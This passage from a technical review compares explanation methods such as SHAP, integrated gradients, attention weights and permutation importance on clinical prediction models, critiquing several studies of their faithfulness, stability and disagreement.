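Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, so it would need roughly 40 to 50 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, so it would need roughly 3 hours.

Whether SHAP is feasible for such tasks depends on the use, although the study calls it computationally infeasible. Three hundred hours is about 8 seconds per patient, which is acceptable for a doctor who opens one record. An auditor could spread the work over several machines or explain a sample, as the study did. The computing time matters most for a system that updates every patient's score each hour. With 500 patients, SHAP would need about 65 minutes for each hourly round and fall behind, whereas gradient-weighted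 attention would need less than a minute.

Sampling fewer sets of features speeds up KernelSHAP but makes its values noisier. Fan and colleagues reject that compromise because SHAP already scored lower than the gradient methods. Another option is to group the hours of the time series into windows, which cut computing time by 80% in the test of WindowSHAP. A similar saving here would reduce the computing time from 300 hours to 60, but the map would be coarser.

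### Deleted data and unrealistic patients

Deletion tests may produce records that resemble no patient in the training data. Comparing against a random ranking is a partial safeguard, since random deletion also produces strange records. But random deletion tends to leave scattered gaps, which a network can often fill from the hours on either side. If a method's ranking leads to the deletion of a whole run of lactate values, the resulting record is different and possibly stranger. A fairer control would delete random blocks of the same shape.

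The remove-and-retrain test addresses the objection more directly. Researchers delete the top-ranked data from both the training and test records, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The new network has been trained on records with such gaps, so a fall in accuracy reflects lost information.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, ran this test on 43,005 intensive-care stays. The networks predicted death in hospital from 164 features over the first 24 hours, which gave 3,936 cells per patient. The researchers replaced the top-ranked 10% of each patient's cells with the feature's average, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and retrained the networks at every level. One network, IMV-LSTM, has attention weights for both measurements and times, so its raw attention can be compared directly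 with other methods. It was also the most accurate of the five, with an AUC of 0.955. The table shows its area under the precision-recall curve, an accuracy measure suited to rare outcomes, summarised over all levels of deletion. A lower number means a better ranking.

| Ranking of the cells | Accuracy across deletion levels, IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 0.382 |
| Feature ablation | 0.408 |
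| Integrated gradients | 0.465 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.470 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.533 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.554 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.668 |
| Random | 0.669 |
| Feature permutation | 0.677 |

Raw attention weights were clearly better than a random ranking but worse than integrated gradients. Of the three approximations of SHAP, some did better than attention and some did worse, so whether attention is better than SHAP depends on which program computes the SHAP values. Shapley sampling did no better than chance, probably because it averages the effect of each cell over random orders, and with 3,936 cells a small number of orders gives very noisy estimates.

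The two best methods change one value at a time. ArchDetect puts one of the patient's values into an otherwise blank record, while feature ablation replaces one value in the full record. In SHAP's terms, ArchDetect measures a value's effect when it is added first, and feature ablation measures its effect when it is added last.

Feature permutation also did no better than chance, but the version tested measures changes in the model's output, so the result is weak evidence about permutation importance.

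Retraining also has a weakness, because the pattern of replaced values can reveal a patient's risk. Suppose an explanation correctly marks lactate as important only in patients whose lactate is high. The test replaces lactate with the average value in those patients and leaves the normal values of the others unchanged. The new network can learn that a lactate exactly equal to the average means a high risk, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct explanation scores badly. A ranking that put lactate first for every patient would remove the information completely and score better. The test therefore favours methods that rank the same features for everybody, and it may make more patient-specific rankings look worse than they are.

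Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 explanation methods on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They replaced the points each method ranked highest with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to detect. The altered signal still looks roughly like a heartbeat, so they didn't need to retrain the networks. With 30% of the points replaced, the AUC fell to about 0.65 for DeepLiftSHAP and about 0.75 for most of the methods. For GradCAM, which builds its maps from the network's last layers, it was still 0.92. None of the 12 methods used attention weights.

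### Retraining the same network

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 variants of a recurrent network with attention, each from random starting values. The networks predicted death and classified patients by severity from hospital time series with many features. For the same patient, attention scores differed significantly between networks, and plots of the weights showed no consistent focus on the same measurements at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions based on such data.

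This is a much larger version of the check Wiegreffe and Pinter made with eight networks on discharge summaries, and the result suggests the same conclusion.

Some retrained copies may have failed to learn. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* trained networks to predict death in intensive care from several random starts. On the MIMIC data, four of five runs reached an AUC of about 0.93 and the fifth reached only 0.61. On two other databases, one run in four failed similarly. The failures disappeared when training started from a network already trained on MIMIC. If a fifth of all copies failed, 36% of random pairs would include at least one failed copy, and the two explanations would differ for that reason alone. The results of a retraining test therefore need to include the accuracy of the copies alongside their explanations.

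Retraining a model changes other explanations as well as attention weights. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses, using 873,710 recordings. The mean AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then applied 12 explanation methods, including three approximations of SHAP. For each method, they correlated the maps that networks trained for the same diagnosis produced for the same recording, with 1 meaning identical patterns. The correlation averaged 0.52 across methods. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65, and the extremes were 0.29 and 0.82. None of the SHAP approximations was at either extreme.

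SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, was the most stable method, and deleting the points it ranked highest reduced accuracy the most. But its maps kept some of their pattern when Arends and colleagues replaced all of the network's learned weights with random ones. Part of its stability must therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat, which doesn't depend on the network. Stability across retraining is not enough to show that a method explains the network, because a method that highlighted the tallest peak in every ECG would also be perfectly stable.

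SHAP rankings can also change a lot in ordinary risk models. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) computed SHAP values for each model in an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model but ranked near the bottom in some of the others.

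### Why correlated features change places

Systolic and diastolic pressure rise and fall together, so a model can rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated like this, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects how the model uses the features, a stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties.

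When two features are interchangeable, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. A complete ranking cannot declare a tie, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Lean, a computer proof checker, has verified this proof.

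The size of the problem depends on the type of model. In a simplified account of gradient boosting, where each tree corrects the ones before it, whichever of two correlated features the first tree chooses keeps an advantage. Its importance exceeds the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation, or about 5 when ρ is 0.9. The factor is smaller in real boosted models, and in random forests the two importances become more equal as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

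Their remedy is to train many models and average the SHAP importances, which gives interchangeable features equal importance. Suppose the true gap between two features (Δ) is 1 percentage point, and the gap in a single model varies around that with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points. Their formula for the number of models needed, 2.71 × σ²/Δ², gives 2.71 × 4/1, or 11 after rounding up. If the noise is normally distributed, there is then about a 5% chance that the averages rank the two features in the wrong order.

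The averaged ranking is useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an illness. It is less useful to a hospital that runs one model, because the average includes models the hospital doesn't use. If the installed model relies on diastolic pressure, a faulty diastolic reading will distort its predictions, regardless of how much the other 10 models rely on it.

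This kind of instability is therefore not always a fault in the explanation. Meng and colleagues found a similar difference between types of network. ArchDetect ranked lactate among the 50 most important features for IMV-LSTM but for none of the other four networks, though all five were trained on data from the same patients. An explanation that ranked lactate equally in all five might have been wrong about some of them.

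### How attention can be both unstable and faithful

Fan and colleagues measured how faithful gradient-weighted maps were to particular trained networks, whereas Yadav and Subbian measured how raw weights varied between networks. Both findings can be true because the studies evaluated different explanations and measured different properties.

In the simple attention layer described earlier, an hour's contribution to the score is its weight times its push, the amount it adds per unit of weight. All four networks in this invented example give the same patient a score of 0.8.

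| Network | Attention weights, hours 1 and 2 | Pushes, hours 1 and 2 | Contributions, hours 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 and 0.8 | 2 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 |
| D | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.8 |

Networks A and B use both hours equally, but their raw attention weights are highest at different hours. This difference arises by chance in training, because a network can give an hour a small weight and compensate by making the prediction more sensitive to that weight. Multiplying the weights by their gradients removes the difference, and the two gradient-weighted maps are identical.

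Networks C and D actually use different hours. This can happen when software carries a laboratory result forward, so that both hours hold the same value and a network can use either. The gradient-weighted maps for C and D differ as much as the raw weights, and each map is faithful to its own network.

Retrained copies of a hospital network probably differ both in their raw attention weights and in the data they use. Computing raw and gradient-weighted maps for the same set of copies could separate the two. If the gradient-weighted maps agreed much better, most of the variation in the raw weights would not reflect differences in the data used. If they disagreed just as much, the networks would be using different data, and no faithful method could give them all the same explanation. Fan and colleagues' comparison cannot settle this, because a deletion test measures only how well an explanation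 matches one network.

A hospital can reasonably use a gradient-weighted map to check which inputs drive the network it has installed. When the supplier retrains the network, the explanation for a given patient will probably change even if the predicted risk does not. A researcher looking for early signs of an illness needs patterns that recur across many retrained copies of the network, and a map from one copy is weak evidence of those.

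### Explanations at five-minute intervals

Most of these tests explain one prediction per stay, but many intensive-care systems make a new prediction every few minutes. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied 14 explanation methods on a network that predicts circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. A patient counts as in circulatory failure if their lactate is above 2 mmol/L and they either have a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or are receiving a drug that acts on the blood vessels. The data had values for 231 features every five minutes for seven days. The network, a small transformer with an AUC of 0.97, cannot use data from after the moment of prediction.

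Yadav and Subbian examined the maps of two patients by eye. For each patient, they compared two predictions made five minutes apart during an episode of circulatory failure, and reported three main problems with the SHAP, gradient and permutation methods:

- The maps changed substantially between the two predictions, although a patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes.
- The gradient and SHAP methods gave most of the credit to the current time step and left the earlier hours almost blank.
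- The permutation maps looked like random noise.

The first two problems may be partly the same one. Suppose a network uses only the latest lactate reading. The map for step 199 has one dark cell at step 199, and the map for step 200 has one at step 200. The dark cells don't overlap when the maps are compared cell by cell, but the maps are identical when aligned by time before the prediction. Researchers should align maps this way before they call the explanations unstable.

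Crediting the current step may also be correct, because a network can ignore old readings that nearly match the newest. The same may be true of the liver disease records, where marginal SHAP credited only the last visit. A nearly blank map may describe the network accurately, even though it is disappointing for a doctor who wants to know how the crisis developed.

The permutation maps are probably noisy because the method shuffles only one of 465,696 cells at a time. Shuffling a single reading has almost no effect while its neighbours stay in place, so the maps mostly show the chance effect of the shuffle. As in the test by Meng and colleagues, these maps are not permutation importance in the strict sense.

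Yadav and Subbian also object that the deletion and permutation maps for a given moment assigned importance to later readings. In a network that blocks future data, changing a later reading cannot alter an earlier prediction. That importance probably comes from how the calculation combined predictions made at different times, so a researcher who sees it should check the set-up before suspecting the method.

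Another doubt about the comparison is that the maps come from patients already in circulatory failure, although the task is to predict its start in patients who are not yet in it. The network's output may mean little during failure, and any method's explanations of it would then be erratic.

The study's preferred methods with built-in smoothness are DynaMask and ExtremalMask. Both learn a mask that hides as much of the record as possible while keeping the prediction the same, and both reward masks that change gradually over time. Their maps were smoother, and the scores rose as the onset approached. But a method that rewards smooth maps will produce them even for a network that reacts to sudden changes, so smoothness is not evidence of faithfulness. A deletion test on many patients would be a better comparison. *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) has since added uncertainty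 estimates to ExtremalMask.

The RETAIN attention network gave smooth attributions, but they covered a narrow range. The large ones appeared mainly after failure had begun. RETAIN was designed for patient histories made up of separate visits, which are very different from a continuous seven-day recording.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports similar rapid changes in other recordings. Maps from DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks, oscillated from one moment to the next, while integrated gradients produced steady blocks. The paper attributes the oscillation to DeepSHAP recalculating the scores at each time step without smoothing. This supports the observation that SHAP maps can look unstable, but the paper, like Yadav and Subbian's study, assumes that a good explanation changes smoothly.

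### Comparing explanations with recorded alarms

An earlier benchmark, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), tested explanations of models that predict whether a ward patient at an Australian hospital will trigger a red-flag alert within eight hours. The hospital's system records which vital sign set off each alert, so if a model predicts an alert correctly and the explanation ranks oxygen saturation first, the team can check whether oxygen saturation was the trigger. The models' inputs were current values and summaries such as the minimum or the slope, not raw sequences.

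The experiments used SHAP to explain boosted trees. For a neural network, they used both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the prediction back through the layers. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is the match rate after removing patients whose top feature was length of stay, which can never be a trigger.

| Model and explanation | Length of stay ranked first | Match with the trigger | Match among other patients |
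|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 37% | 48% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 13% | 69% | 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor | 2.7% | 73% | 75% |

Nearly all of the difference between the rows comes from how often length of stay ranked first. The boosted trees may well have relied on it, as SHAP indicated, since patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. The benchmark therefore measures how well an explanation warns of the next problem, and an explanation that is faithful to the model can score badly. The match rates also need a comparison with a fixed guess. If oxygen saturation caused 70% of the alerts, a label that always read "oxygen saturation" would match 70% of the time.

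Brankovic and colleagues also trained each model five times. SHAP rankings averaged over all patients hardly changed between runs, while those from deep Taylor decomposition were the least consistent. This looks more favourable to SHAP than the Framingham result, but averaging over a cohort hides changes in individual patients' rankings. The Framingham models also differed in their training data as well as their starting values.

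For individual patients, the explanations agreed well only on the leading feature. Across methods and runs, explanations for the alert models had the same leading feature 84% of the time, the same top two 20% of the time and the same top three less than 3% of the time. The 84% presumably leaves out some patients, because the gap between 37% and 2.7% in the table would alone keep full agreement below 66%. For a second set of models, which predicted whether children would return to hospital within 30 days, the explanations had the same leading feature 55% of the time and the same top two less than 1% of the time.

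The direction of the SHAP values followed the same pattern. In the alert models, the boosted trees and the neural network agreed on whether the leading feature raised or lowered the risk in 99% of cases, but in only 58% when the team counted every feature. In the readmission models, the figures were 97% and 41%. A clinician therefore has some reason to trust the direction of the first bar in a SHAP plot from these models, but very little reason to trust the tenth.

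## Studies that report several methods on the same patients

Researchers can compare two explanations of the same model without knowing the correct explanation, because they only have to measure how much the rankings differ. They can measure this in several ways, which can give very different results.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing methods, they mostly looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their direction. All but one thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, because each method has its own scale.

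The team turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top k features of each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two lists have in common.
- Rank agreement is the share that both lists put in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same direction.
- Signed rank agreement is the share with the same position and the same direction.

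Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement can be calculated for any chosen set of features. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

Here are two invented explanations of one patient's sepsis prediction, in percentage points.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
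| Lactate | +11 | +7 |
| Respiratory rate | +6 | +8 |
| Creatinine | +5 | −4 |
| Temperature | −3 | −1 |
| Heart rate | +1 | +2 |

Both methods have the same top three features, so feature agreement for k = 3 is 1. The direction matches for lactate and respiratory rate but not for creatinine, so sign agreement is 2/3. Only creatinine has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. No feature matches on both position and direction, so signed rank agreement is 0. Over all five features, the rank correlation is 0.8, and 8 of the 10 pairs are in the same order. A paper could therefore report complete agreement or none, depending on the measure.

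The number of features also affects how to interpret feature agreement. On average, two random rankings share 71% of their top five when there are 7 features, but only 25% when there are 20. A feature agreement of 0.7 is therefore no better than chance with 7 features but well above chance with 20.

Sign agreement doesn't apply to permutation importance or attention weights, which have no sign. Researchers have to average SHAP values or attention weights over patients before comparing them with permutation importance.

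### What the measurements found

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, but did not test permutation importance or attention. One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, with the COMPAS score as the outcome. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Agreement was lower for a credit dataset with 20 features, and lower still for news articles, where the features are words. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Disagreement was at least as large for neural networks as for logistic regression.

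Part of the drop in agreement from 7 to 20 features is expected by chance, because two random lists have an average rank agreement of 1/7 with 7 features and 1/20 with 20. This doesn't affect the comparison between logistic regression and neural networks, since both used the same features.

Among the four gradient methods, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input value agreed closely with integrated gradients, but agreement across these pairs was poor. In a linear model, the plain gradient is just the coefficient, and the second pair multiplies that coefficient by the patient's value or by its distance from a reference. The first pair therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, whereas the second measures how much the feature contributed. Some of the disagreement that the study counted arises because the methods measure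 different things.

The team also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same defendant. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such disagreements, they either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

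When methods rank features differently, measures of agreement show how large the difference is but not which ranking is right. Even methods that agree closely can be wrong, since they can share an error.

### Fifty features from Dutch general practice

Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, used the records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who had visited their general practitioner. Within 90 days of the visit, 5,623 (1.9%) had died. They selected 50 features with a lasso and trained a logistic regression on them to predict these deaths. The model had an AUC of 0.78.

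They ranked the features by the size of their coefficients, by permutation importance and by SHAP value. The table lists the top five features from each ranking, with some names shortened.

| Rank | Coefficient | Permutation importance | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infected corneal ulcer | Infected corneal ulcer | Vascular disorder of the pelvis |
| 2 | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Infected corneal ulcer |
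| 3 | Affective psychosis | Antibiotics for the skin | Affective psychosis |
| 4 | High blood pressure | Temozolomide | Goserelin |
| 5 | Tumour in the chest | Tumour in the chest | Calcium channel blockers |

The three top-five lists contain nine different features. Feature agreement is 0.6 between the coefficients and either of the other methods, and 0.4 between permutation importance and SHAP. Two random top fives from 50 features would average 0.1, so the lists overlap more than expected by chance. The differences are larger lower in the rankings. Goserelin, a hormone treatment for prostate and breast cancer, ranked 45th by coefficient, 27th by permutation importance and 4th by SHAP.

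Markus and colleagues attribute the variation to the methods' different aims, since permutation importance explains performance while coefficients and SHAP values explain predictions. Different aims can't account for all of it, because goserelin's largest gap is between its coefficient and its SHAP value, which both explain predictions. Several choices in the study probably also contributed.

One is the use of accuracy as the score for permutation importance. As in the earlier lactate example, shuffling a feature changes the accuracy only when it moves a patient across the cut-off. If the cut-off is the usual 50%, the odds of death for a patient of average risk would have to rise about 52-fold to cross it, so a feature that raises the risk from 2% to 10% in thousands of patients could score zero. Most of the 50 features probably scored near zero, in which case their order would be largely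 due to chance. Temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug for brain tumours, may have ranked fourth by permutation importance because it is one of the few features that can raise a patient's risk close to 50%. It ranked 13th by coefficient and 11th by SHAP.

Ranking by coefficient has a different weakness, because the coefficients of rare features are estimated from few patients. Ignoring the other features and the lasso's penalty, the coefficient for a corneal ulcer would be about 2.2 if 3 of 20 patients with an ulcer died, but about 1.0 if only 1 did. An infected corneal ulcer in the past 30 days is surely rare even among 289,082 patients, so it may rank first because of a handful of deaths. Markus and colleagues warn against reading the listed features as risk factors.

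### How common a feature is

A feature's SHAP ranking depends on how many patients have it, and its coefficient does not. Take a linear model with a yes/no feature that is present in a share p of patients and has coefficient b. The marginal SHAP value is b(1 − p) for patients who have the feature and −bp for those who don't. The average absolute value is

p × |b|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |b|p = 2p(1 − p)|b|

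In a logistic regression, the formula holds on the log-odds scale. A coefficient of 2 at a prevalence of 1% gives 0.04, and a coefficient of 0.2 at a prevalence of 50% gives 0.10, so the second feature ranks higher by SHAP although its coefficient is a tenth as large.

Permutation importance has a similar formula if the score is squared error, the coefficients are correct and the features are independent. Shuffling changes a patient's value with probability 2p(1 − p), and each change moves the prediction by b, so the importance is 2p(1 − p)b². As before, squaring b gives more weight to strong, rare features. The table shows three features of one such model.

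| Feature | Share of patients | Coefficient | Average absolute SHAP value | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare drug | 1% | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Chronic disease | 10% | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Common complaint | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Each method ranks the three features in a different order, even though the model is additive and the calculations are correct. The three orders would be the same if the features were equally common.

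The formula explains why a common feature with a modest coefficient can rank high by SHAP, as calcium channel blockers may have done in the Dutch data. It doesn't explain the rank of goserelin, which has a small coefficient and few users and so should be near the bottom. An infected corneal ulcer should also rank low by SHAP, unless its coefficient is very large.

The way the team averaged the SHAP values may be responsible. They averaged each feature's values over 1,000 random patients and ranked the features by absolute value, but their description doesn't make clear which step came first. If they averaged first, positive and negative values would have cancelled out. In a linear model, the average is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's prevalence in the sample and in the background data. If both come from the same population, that difference is due to chance. For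 1,000 patients, the average would typically be about 0.006 for the rare drug in the table and 0.003 for the common complaint. Such a ranking would be mostly noise and would favour rare features with large coefficients, which could explain the corneal ulcer. A feature like goserelin could also rank higher if the sample happened to contain unusually many or few users.

*Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure what increases disagreement between methods, by changing elements of the complexity of real datasets and measuring the effect. The team used two datasets from the same Dutch database and two public ones. This is a better design than comparing unrelated studies, which differ in many ways at once. *Challenges of Estimating Global Feature Importance in Real-World Health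 Care Data* (2023) uses health records to examine how much computing these methods need, how to choose between them and how to interpret their results. It concludes that practitioners need guidance on what to do when the methods disagree.

### A diabetes model built from two sources

Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on 12 features. They combined 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a US telephone survey. Only age and body mass index appeared in both sources. When a patient's source lacked a feature, they filled in the median value. About 72% of patients therefore have the same filled-in values for blood glucose and for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months.

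The three methods ranked the features very differently. SHAP ranked high blood pressure 1st, LIME ranked it 8th and permutation importance ranked it 12th. They ranked eating vegetables 10th, 11th and 2nd, respectively. The paper gives the highest rank correlation between any two methods as 0.11 in the introduction but 0.24 in the abstract. Recalculating from the published rankings gives 0.11 for SHAP and LIME, −0.45 for SHAP and permutation importance, and −0.30 for permutation importance and LIME. These values also fit the published p-values, so 0.11 appears to be correct. With 12 features, only correlations beyond about ±0.58 are statistically significant, so none of these is. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan call their finding preliminary.

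The paper argues that the methods capture different aspects of importance, which is true in general, but how the rankings were produced may matter more here. The model combines a random forest with two kinds of boosted trees, but the algorithm proposed for clinical use calculates SHAP values for the random forest alone. If the published SHAP ranking was produced in the same way, SHAP and permutation importance were applied to different models. The random forest may also have had little influence on the combined prediction. One table gives it a weight of −1.05, which would reverse the direction of its SHAP values, while the discussion gives 0.53.

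Some of the paper's explanations for individual features also don't fit the data. It attributes the low permutation importance of HbA1c to shuffling, which replaces a constant with the same constant. But this happens only when both patients have the made-up value, and since 72% of patients have it, that is about half of the time (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The other half of patients get a different HbA1c value, so the low score needs another explanation. The paper gives a similar reason for why high blood pressure ranks last, but that feature comes from the survey, so it is real for 72% of patients and constant for only 28%.

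The paper suggests that high blood pressure ranks first by SHAP because it interacts with high cholesterol and hypertension. An interaction with high cholesterol is possible, since both variables come from the survey. Hypertension is recorded only in the clinical data, so no patient has real values for both hypertension and high blood pressure.

The proposed software would warn clinicians when a feature's SHAP rank and permutation rank differ by more than three places. In the published rankings, 8 of the 12 features differ by that much, although the paper reports 10. The warnings would appear for every patient without laboratory values, about 72% of patients, so they would do little to help clinicians tell unusual patients from typical ones.

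### SHAP and attention in a sepsis network

Few clinical studies compare SHAP with attention weights. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compares them for a network that predicts sepsis up to six hours ahead. The network combines convolutional layers, which detect short-term patterns, with a transformer. The data came from 40,336 intensive-care patients, in 48-hour windows.

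SHAP and attention weights both gave high importance to heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. SHAP values were relatively high for laboratory measurements such as glucose and white blood cell count, while attention weights were sometimes higher for frequently recorded vital signs. Respiratory rate and temperature received moderate attention but ranked lower by SHAP.

Taparugssanagorn and colleagues suggest that frequent measurements help the network track the patient's course, while a rarely measured laboratory result can still change the risk score directly. This is plausible because, when laboratory results are carried forward, most hours add nothing new about glucose, while heart rate changes every hour. The network could give high attention weights to the hours when heart rate changes and still base much of its risk estimate on glucose.

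The explanation is stronger than the evidence for it, however. The paper compares the SHAP and attention rankings only in words, without a rank correlation or measure of overlap. It is also unclear how the team obtained an attention weight for each feature. They describe a network that divides the 48 hours into 12 four-hour blocks, each containing all the measurements, so its attention weights can rank only the blocks. Yet the paper reports a weight of 0.214 for heart rate and states that each position in the sequence corresponds to one clinical variable, which can't be true of the same layer.

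The SHAP results have better support. SHAP ranked mean arterial pressure, lactate, heart rate, oxygen saturation, white blood cell count and glucose among the leading features for five types of network. For the network with attention, the ranking of the top ten SHAP features had an average rank correlation of 0.91 across data splits, so chance variation in that ranking is less likely to have caused the disagreement over glucose and white blood cells.

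### Three survival studies

Istasy, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning identifies prognosticators of intracranial metastatic disease*, found little disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance. They used the Ontario cancer registry to predict brain metastasis in 86,082 patients with breast cancer and 57,259 with lung cancer. For each cancer, they trained one boosted-tree survival model for brain metastasis and another for death without it. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and by the fall in the C-index after shuffling each feature.

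The study describes the SHAP and permutation importance rankings as broadly concordant for all four models, and the differences it reports are small. Cancer stage ranked first for brain metastasis in both breast and lung cancer. In the model of death from breast cancer, age and stage swapped first and second place between the two methods, but tumour size was third in both. In the corresponding lung cancer model, age ranked above tumour size by permutation importance and below it by SHAP.

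Akbulut, Colak and Guldogan (2026), in *A Leakage-Free Survival-Modelling Benchmark for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Recurrence After Liver Transplantation*, studied 356 patients who had received a liver transplant for liver cancer, 183 of whom had a recurrence. They used permutation importance and SurvSHAP(t) to explain a Cox model with 25 features. Both methods ranked maximum tumour diameter first. The one large difference they found was for alpha-fetoprotein, a blood marker of liver cancer, which ranked second by permutation importance and twelfth by SurvSHAP(t).

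Akbulut and colleagues see no contradiction, because the two methods measure different things. They also note that alpha-fetoprotein is strongly skewed, with extremely high values in a few patients. A ten-place difference in rank is still surprising in a Cox model without interactions, because both scores depend on the same coefficient and the same spread of values.

Sampling noise is one possible cause, since the team used only four sampling repetitions for SurvSHAP(t) to save computing time. They accept that so few repetitions can't separate features with similar scores. But alpha-fetoprotein ranked twelfth, and even the eighth feature scored only 1.52, compared with 6.84 for the second. Noise alone seems unlikely to explain a difference that large. Differences in the inputs could also matter. The team calculated SurvSHAP(t) after replacing extreme values in the data, and alpha-fetoprotein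 accounted for 73 of the 159 extreme values found in a separate check. If they shuffled the original values for permutation importance, the replacement step would have altered the shuffled records too. Running both methods on the same processed data, with more repetitions, would show how much of the gap remains.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether SurvSHAP(t) showed the effect of tumour grade changing over time, as a statistical test had suggested. The contributions of all the leading features grew during the first two years, but grade's share of the total rose only from 15.1% to 15.7%. The researchers sensibly attribute the growth to the widening gap between survival curves and conclude that SurvSHAP(t) gives at most weak support for a changing effect. It can't really give evidence either way, because the model it explains is a Cox model, which can't learn such a change, as in the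 simulation by Krzyziński and colleagues.

Chiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, followed 2,461 patients in Taiwan with newly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, of whom 253 had a stroke, heart attack or other major cardiovascular event. A random survival forest had the best C-index (0.877). They used permutation importance to identify the features on which the model's accuracy depended most, including creatinine, conventional antirheumatic drugs, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and age at diagnosis. They then used SHAP values to show the direction of each feature's effect.

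Using the two methods for different purposes makes sense, but it doesn't protect against a problem in the data. Patients took conventional antirheumatic drugs for an average of 1,038 days, and average follow-up was 44 months, or about 1,340 days. Since the patients were newly diagnosed, most of those treatment days probably fell within follow-up. If so, a long duration partly reflects a long time without an event, and the drugs would look protective even if they had no effect. Both methods would rank the duration highly, as with insulin in the kidney disease example.

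### What separates agreement from disagreement

The four studies that compared SHAP with permutation importance differ in the size of the gaps they report.

| Study | Number of features | Largest reported gap between the two ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Istasy and colleagues, brain metastases | Up to 11 | Neighbouring features swap places |
| Akbulut and colleagues, liver transplants | 25 | 10 places (alpha-fetoprotein) |
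| Markus and colleagues, Dutch primary care | 50 | 23 places (goserelin) |
| Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan, diabetes | 12 | 11 places (high blood pressure) |

A longer list of features allows larger gaps in rank, but the number of features doesn't explain the diabetes result. With 12 features, the largest possible gap is 11 places.

The brain metastasis models had several advantages. Stage is such a strong predictor that it ranks at or near the top by almost any measure. The cohorts were large, which reduces chance variation in permutation importance, and both methods explained the same models. Each feature also had real values for more than 80% of patients, whereas most features in the diabetes data were constant for a large share of patients.

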